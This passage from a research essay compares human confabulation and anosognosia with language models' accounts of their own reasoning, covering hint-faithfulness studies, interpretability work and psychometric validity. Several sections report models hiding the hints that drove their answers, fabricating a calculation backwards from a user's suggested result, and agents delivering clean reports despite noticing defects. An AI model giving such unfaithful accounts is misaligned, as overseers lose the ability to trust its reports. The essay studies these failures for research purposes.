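Researchers from both camps then wrote a joint review, *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020). They agree that patients can detect and locate things across the whole visual field, and that there isn't enough evidence to say whether patients have one consciousness or two. They suggest that patients who said they saw "nothing" may have meant only that they couldn't identify it. This does little to weaken the evidence from the shovel trial. P.S. may have noticed that something appeared on his left, but if he couldn't tell that it was snow, he still gave the wrong reason for his choice.

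More recent work supports the older view that a complete cut leaves the hemispheres badly disconnected. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) tested three patients with a complete cut and one, B.T., who had kept about a centimetre of fibres at the back. In one task, the experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient had to indicate the same spot on that hand or the matching spot on the other. In another, patients had to name objects by touch.

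| Patient | Corpus callosum | Touch located on same hand | Touch located on other hand | Objects in left hand named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B.T. | About 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 5 |
| N.R. | Fully cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 5 |
| T.J. | Fully cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 1 |
| L.J. | Fully cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 5 |

Some of these differences are weakly supported. N.R. named only one object fewer than B.T., but Bekir and colleagues count B.T.'s score as a success and N.R.'s as no better than chance. T.J.'s failure to transfer touch between her hands is much clearer. She also insisted that she felt nothing when holding an object in her left hand, although that hand could locate touches perfectly well.

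T.J. showed a near double dissociation between her hands. Her right hand made all three gestures that the experimenter asked for aloud, but failed both times to copy a pattern with coloured blocks. Her left hand copied five of six patterns but made only four of twelve gestures. There were too few trials to rule out chance. Psychologists usually have to infer a separation from behaviour, but in T.J.'s case a scan shows where the surgeon cut. While her right hand struggled with the blocks, she said that something was wrong with her vision. Bekir and colleagues suggest that this explanation may have come from the interpreter.

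B.T. showed no sign of disconnection in any task. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) reports that B.T.'s surgeon meant to cut all of the roughly 250 million fibres, but stopped because an artery was becoming congested. The researchers tested B.T. about six years later, so his brain had time to reorganise. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues scanned the same group and found that activity in the two hemispheres remained widely coordinated in patients with some fibres left, but not in those with a complete cut. Incomplete cuts may explain why doctors who examined an earlier group of patients in the 1940s found almost no effects. Gazzaniga and others suspect that those operations left some fibres intact.

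### People with intact brains

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued that ordinary people are often no better than P.S. at explaining what they do. They drew partly on a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. One solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord moving. They typically found that solution within 45 seconds.

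When Maier asked people how they had thought of the solution, they said things like "It just dawned on me." A psychology professor described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord. Even they may not have remembered its effect. Maier first gave some people a useless hint, twirling a weight on a cord, and all of them credited that hint and denied that the real one had helped.

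Nisbett and Wilson also asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The stockings were identical, but 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2020), nobody mentioned the position, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

The shoppers may have been less mistaken than this suggests. In 2014, Ben Newell and David Shanks proposed that shoppers examined the pairs from left to right and, finding no difference, chose the last. Position would then have affected only the order in which they looked. A shopper who said "this one seemed best" would have been right about the immediate cause while unaware of a more distant one. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that sceptics who rely on this case are wrong about what introspection (examining one's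 own mental states) is supposed to reveal.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they mostly chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their predictions often failed. Their results can therefore show that people sometimes misreport causes, but not how often. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) call Nisbett and Wilson's article perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies, but they found no research programme that continued it. They tried to fill this gap with their own work on choice blindness, in which people defend choices they never made.

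Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, studied more ordinary decisions. Participants made a hundred choices between pairs of homes to rent, which differed in nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then reported how much each feature had mattered. The researchers estimated each feature's true weight from the choices and compared it with the reported weight.

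The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 in a study of films. About half of the people choosing homes had used only one feature, which is easy to report, but excluding people who did this lowered the correlations only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

People could have worked out their weights from the choices they remembered making, as an observer might. Morris and colleagues therefore showed each person's choices to an observer, who was paid for estimating the weights accurately. The people who had made the choices were more accurate than the observers, so they seem to have had some information the observers lacked.

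These results are compatible with Maier's, because Morris and colleagues put every relevant feature on the screen and later asked about each by name, while nothing told Maier's participants that a moving cord was a clue. *People confabulate with high confidence* suggests another difference, since its full title adds that this happens when people's decisions have only weak internal support. A shopper choosing among four identical pairs of stockings has no such support. People seem fairly good at reporting the considerations they weigh, and much worse at reporting influences they never treated as considerations.

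### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers can test a language model's explanations much as Maier tested people's. They ask a question with and without a hint. If the hint changes the answer, they know the hint was part of the cause and can check whether the explanation mentions it. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the real cause.

Miles Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude in 2023. In one test, they put worked examples before the question, and the right answer to every example was (A). One question was whether the sentence "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was plausible. Without the pattern, the model explained that Rooney was a footballer and that shooting from outside the 18-yard box was part of football, so the sentence was plausible. When the examples followed the pattern and (A) meant "implausible", the model chose (A)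 and explained that the phrase belonged to American football or golf. Turpin and colleagues checked 426 explanations that supported biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

Later models that write a long chain of thought before answering do better, but still often omit what influenced their answers. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models hints such as a professor's opinion or an answer hidden in a file's metadata. When the hint changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left the hint out were longer on average than those that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

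Models can also give unfaithful explanations when nobody has planted a hint. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models whether one thing was larger or earlier than another, then swapped the two and asked again. Sometimes a model answered "yes" both times and wrote a plausible argument for each answer. GPT-4o mini systematically contradicted itself in this way on 13% of question pairs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on 0.04% when it reasoned first. By 2025, the strongest models almost never made this error, at least on this test.

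A chain of thought is more trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the answer. In 2025, the evaluation organisation METR repeated the hint test with hints that were too complicated to use without working them out in writing. The models almost always revealed that they had used the hints. A simple hint can affect the answer through the model's internal calculations alone, so the model doesn't have to mention it in the text.

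P.S. had no way to mention the snow, but a model that leaves a hint out of its explanation still has the hint in its context and can usually repeat it if asked. The model may lack information about how the hint affected its answer, as seems to have been the case for Maier's participants. Or it may have that information and omit it because post-training rewarded arguments that look respectable, and "the professor said so" is a poor argument in an exam even when it is the true reason. Counting how often models mention hints can't distinguish these two explanations.

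### Adding 36 and 59

To find out, researchers have to look inside the model. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, adds 36 and 59. They built a copy of the model with more interpretable components and identified which ones influenced the answer. They then checked their findings by altering the matching activity in the original model.

The model used two paths at once. One estimated the sum. The other worked out only the last digit, which is always 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. Together, the two paths gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

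The model had presumably learned adding and explaining addition as separate skills. Its training text contains many explanations of carrying the 1, and predicting them taught it to explain addition that way. Predicting sums taught it to add by whatever internal method worked. It could therefore explain addition correctly without any information about how it had just added.

"How did you get that?" can also be a request to show that the answer is right, which allows a more charitable reading of these explanations. The school method does show this well, just as P.S.'s remark about the chicken shed gives a good reason to own a shovel. Another case in the same study is harder to excuse. A user asked the model to calculate five times the cosine of 23,423 and round down, and said that they had got 4. The model couldn't calculate the cosine, so it worked backwards from the user's 4 to a cosine of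 0.8 and presented this as a step towards the answer.

These individual cases show that a model's account of its own working can be wrong, but not that it usually is. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Measuring what a model can report

P.S. lacked the information he needed because of a surgical cut, which has no equivalent in language models. The same network produces the answer and the explanation, and while writing the explanation it can still use internal values it calculated for earlier tokens. There is therefore a path from the cause to the explanation, but it may carry little information or go unused. Researchers have to measure how much information gets through, which may differ between kinds of cause.

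Experiments published in June 2026 used a design close to that of Morris and colleagues. Models chose between two made-up profiles with graded features and said which feature had mattered most. The researchers used each model's earlier choices to estimate which feature was probably decisive. These estimates predicted new choices well, so the models were not choosing at random. But the models' reports matched the estimated feature only some of the time. Some mismatches may be due to errors in the estimates, especially where two features mattered almost equally.

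Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris and two colleagues avoided this problem in 2025 by training known preferences into models. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version on choices between things like flats or holidays, which followed randomly chosen preference weights. The training examples showed only the choices, yet the models could afterwards report the weights with some accuracy. Further training in reporting made them more accurate, even about preferences that the researchers hadn't trained into them. A lack of training therefore partly explains the models' poor reports, but it can't explain P.S.'s.

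A model might still get such answers right by inference, as an observer would. Felix Binder and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from the same data. The first model predicted its behaviour more accurately than the second did, much as Morris and colleagues' participants outperformed their observers. The advantage appeared only on simple tasks, such as predicting the second letter of an answer, not on longer ones.

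In the most direct test, Lindsey (2025) recorded the internal activity that went with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to a model's activity while the model was discussing something else. He then asked whether the model noticed an unusual thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept only about 20% of the time, but it almost never reported one when he had added nothing. It sometimes named the concept before writing anything related to it, so in those cases it can't have inferred the concept from its own text.

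Lindsey then made the model appear to have answered "bread" to a remark about a crooked painting, and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called it an accident. When he also added the activity for "bread" at an earlier point in the conversation, the model often accepted the word as its own and sometimes explained why it had chosen it. This suggests that the model was consulting its earlier internal state, and not just judging whether the word made sense. But when it explained the word, it was much like P.S. explaining his shovel, because it gave reasons for a choice that somebody else had caused.

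## Can a system register a deficit that it denies? Anosognosia

Split-brain patients can misidentify the reason for something they did, while some stroke patients believe they did something that they didn't do. When asked to clap, a patient with a paralysed left arm may move only the right hand and then insist that they clapped. Neurologists call this anosognosia for hemiplegia. Hemiplegia is paralysis of one side of the body, and anosognosia, a term Joseph Babinski coined in 1914, is a lack of awareness of one's own deficit. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* describes patients who say they can walk and climb stairs, and who often still deny the paralysis after trying to move and failing.

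These patients may have two conflicting beliefs if they have registered the paralysis they deny. Otherwise, they have only the false belief that they aren't paralyzed.

*The neurological implications of metacognition* puts the frequency of anosognosia at 10–18% among patients with weakness on one side soon after a stroke, but estimates depend heavily on the test. In *Unawareness for motor impairment and distorted perception of task difficulty*, Cocchini, Beschin and Della Sala asked 73 stroke patients with a weak or paralysed arm to rate their ability to do things like clapping, and compared the answers with their carers' ratings. Nearly half the patients counted as anosognosic, including some who overrated themselves only mildly.

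Most known cases follow damage to the right hemisphere, often to the parietal lobe, the insula or the thalamus, with paralysis on the left. But Cocchini, Beschin and Della Sala found almost the same rate after damage to either hemisphere. Earlier studies may have missed cases after left-hemisphere damage, because it often impairs language and the usual tests are interviews. Awareness usually improves with time, according to *Visuospatial Neglect*, though some patients continue to play down their problems.

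### Lifting things with one hand

Someone who knows that their left arm is paralysed will lift a heavy tray with the right hand near the middle. Someone who thinks both arms work will take the right-hand end and leave the other end to the left hand. *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness* (Moro, Pernigo and colleagues, 2011) used this difference to test twelve patients who denied their paralysis. Five of them allowed for the paralysed arm when they acted, and seven did not. Three patients became more willing to admit the problem when they tried to do something.

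Cocchini, Beschin and colleagues (2010), in *Explicit and implicit anosognosia or upper limb motor impairment*, gave 30 patients with right-hemisphere damage a series of tasks that are easier with two hands but possible with one. Patients' actions did not always match what they said, but those with anosognosia tended to start the tasks as if both hands worked, so their behaviour mostly agreed with their denial.

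In their later study, Cocchini, Beschin and Della Sala asked patients whether they would find it easier to do an everyday task that people usually do with one hand, such as combing their hair, or one that takes two, such as folding a sheet. Of the 33 patients who had overestimated what their arms could do, 15 still favoured the one-handed tasks, as patients who know about their paralysis do.

Those 15 patients may not have contradicted themselves. A patient who rates clapping as slightly difficult, when the carer calls it a severe problem, has underestimated the paralysis without denying it. That patient can find one-handed tasks easier than two-handed ones without contradiction.

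Habit may explain why the five patients gripped the object sensibly. The patients in Moro and colleagues' study had had their strokes between three weeks and six months earlier, so they had presumably tipped over many objects since. Patients can learn where to grip without believing that their other arm is paralysed, much as people adjust their step on a familiar staircase without being able to say which stair is too high.

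### Slow answers about disability

Fotopoulou, Pernigo and colleagues (2010), in *Implicit awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, used a verbal task, so a habit of hand movement can't explain their results. They tested seven patients with anosognosia and seven who knew they were paralysed. The patients had to complete short sentences while avoiding the obvious word. Each sentence was about disability, another unpleasant subject or something neutral.

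Compared with the patients who knew about their paralysis, those with anosognosia were particularly slow on the sentences about disability, although they said these sentences had nothing to do with them. Six of the seven showed this pattern individually. The seventh had more damage to the cortex, mostly in frontal areas, including some that help plan movement.

This is the best evidence that patients register something they deny. It is weaker evidence that they believe they are paralysed, because a delay shows only that the topic affects them, not what they believe about it. Doctors and relatives have probably been telling these patients for weeks that they can't move an arm, so a patient who sincerely disagreed might also react to the topic. A patient who had accepted the diagnosis might find it less disturbing.

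### Cold water in the ear

Doctors can stimulate the balance organs by running cold water into the ear. In 1987, Stefano Cappa and his colleagues tried this on four patients with right-hemisphere damage, and the denial of paralysis lifted temporarily in some but not all of them. Bottini, Magnani and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple Dissociations in Patients With Disorders of Body Awareness*, also report that such stimulation can change disturbances of awareness after brain damage.

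The cold water may have given the patients access to something they had already registered, or it may have restored their attention to the paralysed side, letting them discover the paralysis for the first time. One way to tell is to ask them how long the arm has been paralysed. The neurologist V. S. Ramachandran reported in 1995 that a woman who had denied her paralysis said, after the cold water, that she had been paralysed for days. This suggests that she had stored the information all along, although she could also have worked it out from being in a hospital bed.

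### Two beliefs or a missing signal?

The psychiatrist Edwin Weinstein and the psychologist Robert Kahn thought the patients were defending themselves against unbearable news. According to *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia*, they interviewed relatives and found that, before falling ill, patients with anosognosia had more often coped with trouble by denying it. This explanation requires two conflicting states, because a patient has to register the paralysis to have a reason to deny it.

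Motivated denial doesn't explain well why cold water should help. It also predicts that patients will deny whatever distresses them most. Losing the use of an arm is surely more frightening than neglect, a failure to notice things on one side, so patients should deny their weakness more often than their neglect. *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* describes a study of 57 people with right-hemisphere strokes, some of whom also had neglect. Ten were aware of their weakness but not of their neglect, and only two showed the reverse.

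Another explanation is that the brain fails to compare the intended movement with the actual one. When someone decides to raise an arm, the brain predicts what the movement will feel like and checks that prediction against incoming sensations. If the check fails, the patient gets no signal that the arm stayed still, and the intended movement may seem real. This explanation requires only that the signal is missing and that the patient still has an old belief that the arm works.

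The failed comparison explains false claims of movement, but patients can also see the arm lying still, and other people tell them about it. Moro and colleagues also asked their patients about another person with the same paralysis, who was sitting in front of them in a wheelchair. Seven of the twelve overestimated that person's abilities as well as their own. A fault in checking one's own movements shouldn't affect judgements about somebody else.

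A third explanation is that patients receive the evidence but can no longer use it to update their beliefs about the body. Fotopoulou and colleagues propose that people normally become aware of information about movement only after the insula represents it a second time, and that this step fails in these patients. The information could then slow a patient's answers without becoming a belief. This explanation fits the sentence experiment best, and it too requires only one belief, the old one. It doesn't obviously explain why the seven patients misjudged the person in the wheelchair, so there may be more than one kind of anosognosia.

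Someone who believed they were paralysed would reason from that belief, and none of these experiments shows a patient doing so while denying the paralysis. The evidence supports the claim that some patients register the paralysis without acknowledging it, but it doesn't establish that they also believe they are paralysed.

### Models that are simply overconfident

Language models also make false claims about what they can do, and many of these claims have nothing to do with anosognosia. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict whether they would succeed at tasks, and every model was overconfident. But when failure carried a penalty, the models' decisions about which tasks to attempt were roughly rational given the chances they had stated, so they were acting on the same mistaken estimates they reported.

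Other claims are stock answers. If a developer has trained an assistant to say that it can't browse the web, it may keep saying so after someone connects it to a browser. We can detect a stock answer by changing the ability and checking whether the claim changes too. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) did this by degrading the pictures in questions given to a small model. In all 19 conditions, the model's average stated confidence was between 87% and 90%, even when poor light had cut its accuracy to 22%. Stated confidence that barely changes as accuracy falls is very weak evidence about what the model has registered.

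### Damage that shows up inside a model

A model would match anosognosia only if it denied a failure while having an internal signal of that failure, and the signal affected something else the model did.

Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, looked for the first two by deliberately impairing models with quantisation, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory and can make its answers worse. They asked four models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, whether they were quantised or had an anomaly, and the answers were not consistently related to the truth. Yet a probe of the models' internal activity distinguished the original models from versions at two levels of quantisation almost perfectly.

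Some patients become more aware of their paralysis after watching a video of themselves, so Izawa and colleagues also had the models read their own output. This didn't help, probably because the output showed almost no trace of the quantisation. Further training taught the models to report how precisely their parameters were stored, but they failed when the researchers used a different method of quantisation, because they had learned to name particular patterns of activity rather than to recognise an impairment.

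The probe's success doesn't show that a model had registered anything, just as a radiologist's seeing a stroke on a scan doesn't show that the patient knows about it. Rounding the parameters changes nearly every number the model calculates, so it isn't surprising that a probe can find a difference. The experiment provides no evidence that this difference guides the model's other behaviour.

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tested whether an internal signal of error affected the model's answers. They planted wrong intermediate results in arithmetic problems given to small models (3 to 8 billion parameters). Their probes for this signal ranked an altered problem above a clean one more than 98% of the time. But the same probes were no better than chance at predicting which planted errors would turn a right answer into a wrong one.

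The models hardly ever expressed doubt about the planted errors, but failing to mention an error is different from denying it. The signal also seems to have had no effect on the outcome of the problem. These models solved less than a third of the problems without planted errors, so they may have been too weak to use the signal.

Probes that seem to detect mistakes may instead detect hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that, early in a model's reasoning, internal activity added little to predictions of which questions the model would answer correctly, once question difficulty was taken into account. That activity could still help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which is a fairer test because the difficulty is constant.

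In *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026), models working as a team under a coordinating model acknowledged in their own words that there was a defect, but delivered a report that looked clean. The paper compares this with anosodiaphoria, in which patients know about their paralysis but seem not to care. The comparison fits the behaviour, but the defect was in the material the models were checking, not in their own abilities.

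### Approving an answer, then dropping it

The closest match is *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026). Google's Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and got about three-quarters of them right. The researchers then showed it each of its answers, asked whether the answer was correct, yes or no, and then asked what it believed the correct answer to be. Gemma answered yes for 68% of its wrong answers, then changed 27% of those.

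A probe could predict which of these approved errors Gemma would change. It used Gemma's internal activity immediately after the answer, before the model had read the request to check it. Given one approved error that Gemma later changed and one that it kept, the probe ranked them correctly 87% of the time, compared with 56% for predictions from the model's outputs, such as its stated confidence. So Gemma had an internal signal of errors it denied, and it was more likely to change an answer when that signal was stronger.

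Gemma's answers may still reflect one uncertain belief. Someone who is 60% sure of an answer may mark it as correct, then switch when asked again, because the repeated question suggests a mistake. Gemma's "yes" might likewise mean only "probably". Gemma also changed its answer at the next question, whereas a patient with anosognosia can look at a motionless arm and say that it moved.

On a subset of 1,929 questions, Gemma approved 59% of its own wrong answers but only 31% of plausible wrong answers made up by another model. This resembles the pattern in four of Moro and colleagues' patients, who misjudged their own abilities but not those of the person in the wheelchair. But Gemma's own errors are the wrong answers it finds most convincing, so it would probably have approved many of them regardless of their source.

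Kumaran and colleagues also scrambled the answer that Gemma was supposed to check, which almost abolished its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the model's original activity at the single point after the answer brought back about three-quarters of that ability. The signal can therefore affect the yes-or-no verdict, but the experiment didn't test whether it also causes the later change of answer.

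To test that, researchers could weaken the signal in cases where Gemma approves a wrong answer and later drops it. If Gemma still approved the answer but no longer dropped it, the signal would be affecting the model's next action but not its verdict on the answer. If both responses changed, a single estimate with two thresholds would be the simpler explanation.

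## Do tests built for people measure the same thing in language models?

Asking Gemma whether its own answer is correct looks a lot like asking a stroke patient whether they can move their arm, but the comparison is only informative if both questions measure the same thing. Psychologists designed most of the tests discussed so far for people, and a test will often produce a number even when used on the wrong subject. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero doesn't mean that the robot is dead.

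Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what its users say it measures. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, explains that validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores, not to the test itself, so a test that works for people needs new evidence before anyone uses it on models. On a strict view that Lin describes, a test is valid only if the respondent has the attribute it is meant to measure and changes in that attribute cause changes in the score.

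The warehouse fire experiment can measure different things in people and language models. People had to remember the claim about paint and its correction, so their answers are evidence about how beliefs are stored. A model that reads the same messages still has all of them in its context when it answers. If it blames the paint, it may have misread them, so its answer isn't evidence about stored beliefs even when it matches the people's.

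*Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* lists "interpreting alignment as explanation" as one of the six, where alignment means that models and people give matching answers. A researcher who finds the human pattern in a model has to show that the test measures the same thing in models and people, and that the pattern has the same cause, before concluding that the model organises its beliefs as people do.

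### Equal scores, different meanings

A test has measurement invariance if two respondents with the same amount of a trait have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues use a simple formula for one item of a questionnaire:

answer = α + λ · trait + noise

Here α is the answer that the item tends to get when the trait is at zero, and λ, called the loading, is how strongly the trait affects the answer. If people and models have the same λ but different α, a researcher can compare one model with another but can't compare the average model with the average person. Similarly, a thermometer that always reads five degrees too high still shows which of two days was warmer, but its readings can't be compared directly with those of an accurate thermometer. If λ differs as well, the item doesn't measure the trait the same way in both groups.

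Similar averages can hide such a failure. Suppose a model answers 4 out of 5, meaning "agree", to both "I am outgoing" and "I am quiet". The second item is scored in reverse, so its 4 becomes a 2 and the model's average for extraversion is 3. That looks like a human score, since people's averages on the main personality traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 in one sample. But the model agreed with everything, so its λ is zero and the score contains no information about extraversion.

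### Models that have read the test

Psychologists publish their tests, often with the right answers and people's common mistakes. A model's training text may contain all of this, so the model could copy either the right answer or the human mistake. If it still gives the paint as the cause after the correction, it may be repeating what psychology papers report about people.

Contamination can also make a model's beliefs look compartmentalized. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) describes a test of false beliefs on which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to zero when the story put an object *on* a box instead of *in* it. It seems more likely that the model recognised a familiar kind of story and gave the usual answer than that it could reason about other people's beliefs only in certain situations. GPT-4 is an old model, but Malek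 and colleagues (2025) found similar failures in stronger models, which did worse on easy puzzles that resembled famous ones.

Personality questionnaires are especially easy for a model to recognise because their items appear word for word on the web. Models' answers to them can look stable and coherent, but according to Lin's review, two studies from 2025 suggest that the coherence can disappear when the wording and context are less familiar.

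Researchers can reduce the problem by writing new items, and it is easy to invent another fire with another cause. But training on the original item may still affect a model's answers to a close paraphrase. Outsiders also usually can't check whether a commercial model was trained on an item, because developers rarely disclose their training text.

### Preferences that depend on a label

In one study, GPT models facing moral dilemmas seemed to prefer saving more lives, and saving people over animals. When Oh and Demberg (2025) changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of these preferences reversed. Lin reports that such trivial changes could make models change their answers more than 70% of the time.

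It is much simpler to suppose that the labels themselves affected the answers than that the models had one set of moral beliefs for each style of label, as a fragmentationist could propose. Researchers can check this by asking every question with each label in each position. If the preference disappears when they average over the versions, it probably had little to do with morality.

Unstable answers also make it easy to find dissociations that aren't there, just as measurement error can make one human attitude look like two. A gap between two tests therefore suggests a dissociation only if it is larger than the gap between two versions of the same test.

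The strongest models seem less sensitive to wording. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* found that these models' answers stayed largely coherent across sixteen prompts about the same case, though wording might still affect their answers on other tasks.

### Items that do not hang together

People who agree that they are talkative usually disagree that they are shy. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises earlier research in which three models didn't show this consistency on a standard personality questionnaire. They tended to agree with items whether the items described a trait or its opposite, a bias of up to 1.5 points on the scale, and their answers didn't fall into the five groups that people's answers do. Yet Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how well the items of a scale agree, was sometimes acceptable,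 so a researcher who calculated only alpha could have missed the problem.

In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires designed for people. The questionnaires covered topics as different as empathy, values and well-being, but a single component explained 47.1% of the differences between the models' scores. A component is a weighted combination of scores that captures as much of their variation as possible. People's scores on different questionnaires are also correlated, so the percentage alone doesn't show that models differ from people.

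Models that scored high on the component were more willing to agree with statements about feelings and bodily sensations, and less willing to agree with socially desirable ones. Plisiecki and colleagues also asked the models to answer as a typical human would, and identified the items on which this made the models disagree less. A score based on those items correlated at 0.86 with the component. So when two models get different empathy scores, the difference may partly reflect how readily they claim to have an inner life.

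This interpretation is incomplete, because human ratings of the items' meaning explained only 22% of the variation in how strongly the items were related to the component. But it suggests one way a model could look divided without being divided. If post-training has taught a model not to describe itself as a person, it may deny on a questionnaire that it worries about mistakes, then check its work obsessively. The denial would be a habit of speech, so the contrast would be weak evidence about how the model stores its beliefs.

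Some questionnaires work better than others. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) had 37 models answer workplace surveys and measured how closely the grouping of their answers matched the grouping of people's answers, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Questionnaire | Average match with people | Match expected by chance | Models that beat chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | All 30 with a usable result |
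| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |

The engagement questionnaire has the higher match, but it is much weaker evidence, because almost any set of answers would have matched quite well.

A close match with human results may reflect how a system was built. The system in *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) closely reproduced the pattern of correlations between human personality traits (*r* = 0.95), partly because its designers had built those correlations into it.

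### A thousand answers from one model

Suppose a researcher gives a model an account of a fire, retracts the account's claim about paint, and asks whether paint or faulty wiring more likely caused the fire. Of 1,000 sampled answers, 600 name paint. If the model were equally likely to give either answer, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be less than one in a billion.

That is excellent evidence that this model, given this prompt, favours the paint, but it isn't evidence about a thousand believers. Statisticians use the term pseudoreplication for treating repeated observations of one thing as observations of many. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* gives the example of a network simulation that records a million packets of data in a single run, which it describes as "one experimental unit, observed a million times".

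To draw a conclusion about retractions in general, the researcher needs more than one story. Suppose the 1,000 answers come from 20 stories, with 50 answers to each, and 60% still favour the retracted cause. Answers to the same story tend to resemble each other, so they carry less information than 1,000 independent answers would. *GYROval* (2026) cites a formula from survey research for how much less:

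design effect = 1 + ρ(*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of answers per story, and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same story. If ρ is 0.4, the design effect is 1 + 0.4 × 49, or 20.6. The 1,000 answers are then equivalent to only about 49 independent ones, and the *p*-value rises from less than one in a billion to about 0.16. Sampling more answers hardly helps, because even a million answers to each of the 20 stories would be equivalent to no more than 20/0.4, or 50, independent ones.

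The difference can be just as large in real research. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit. For one of its measurements, counting every answer separately would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold.

If the conclusion is about language models in general, each model counts as one observation. Suppose the researcher samples 1,000 answers from each of ten models, and seven models favour the paint while three favour the wiring. Despite the 10,000 answers, there are only ten observations, and ten tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly about a third of the time.

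Even ten overstates the number of independent subjects, because models often share training text and methods. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave questionnaires about the nature of the world to eight models from six developers. They treated each model as one subject and repeated runs as repeated measurements. They reported how many models agreed and how far each one shifted between conditions, because the models were not independent.

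Neuropsychologists also draw conclusions from single patients, such as P.S., who chose the snow shovel. They can generalize from one patient because they assume most human brains have the same basic layout. Researchers have less reason to assume this about models from different developers, so if they find a split in one model, they need to test for it separately in others.

### Stand-ins for lesions, childhood and reaction times

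Dissociations in people are most convincing when there is evidence besides their answers. A scan shows where the surgeon cut T.J.'s corpus callosum. Children think the sun is alive before they learn biology, and some people with Alzheimer's disease think so again. Students hesitate over statements about the Earth's orbit even when they answer correctly. Each of these could be misleading alone, but they are unlikely to all point to the same split by chance.

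Ablation, which means switching off some of a model's components, is the counterpart of a lesion. Lin thinks that anyone who claims that a model works like a human mind needs evidence from ablation or another direct intervention on the model's internals. Ablation has advantages over brain injury because a researcher can choose exactly what to damage, test the same model before and after, and then undo the damage.

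But a network that has lost some components is in a state that never occurred in training, so it may fail because of the general disruption rather than the loss of a particular piece of information. Researchers can check for this by comparing the result with the effect of switching off the same number of randomly chosen components. Conversely, an important component may look useless because others compensate for its loss. Damage can also produce a double dissociation even if both tasks use the same main parts, as Chater and Ganis found with their memory circuit.

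The closest equivalent to childhood in a language model is a series of checkpoints, copies that developers save at different stages of training. Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 70B before and after post-training, using an 18-item questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. The model scored within the human range on good, safe and alive before post-training, and significantly lower on all three afterwards.

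Post-training may have given the model a bleaker outlook, but the questionnaire may also not measure the same thing in both versions, because the earlier one continues text and the later one answers as an assistant. The researcher therefore needs to show measurement invariance between checkpoints as well as between people and models. A series of checkpoints would be more informative than two, but few developers release one. Even a full series would show only the order in which a model learned things, which depends on how developers arranged the training text.

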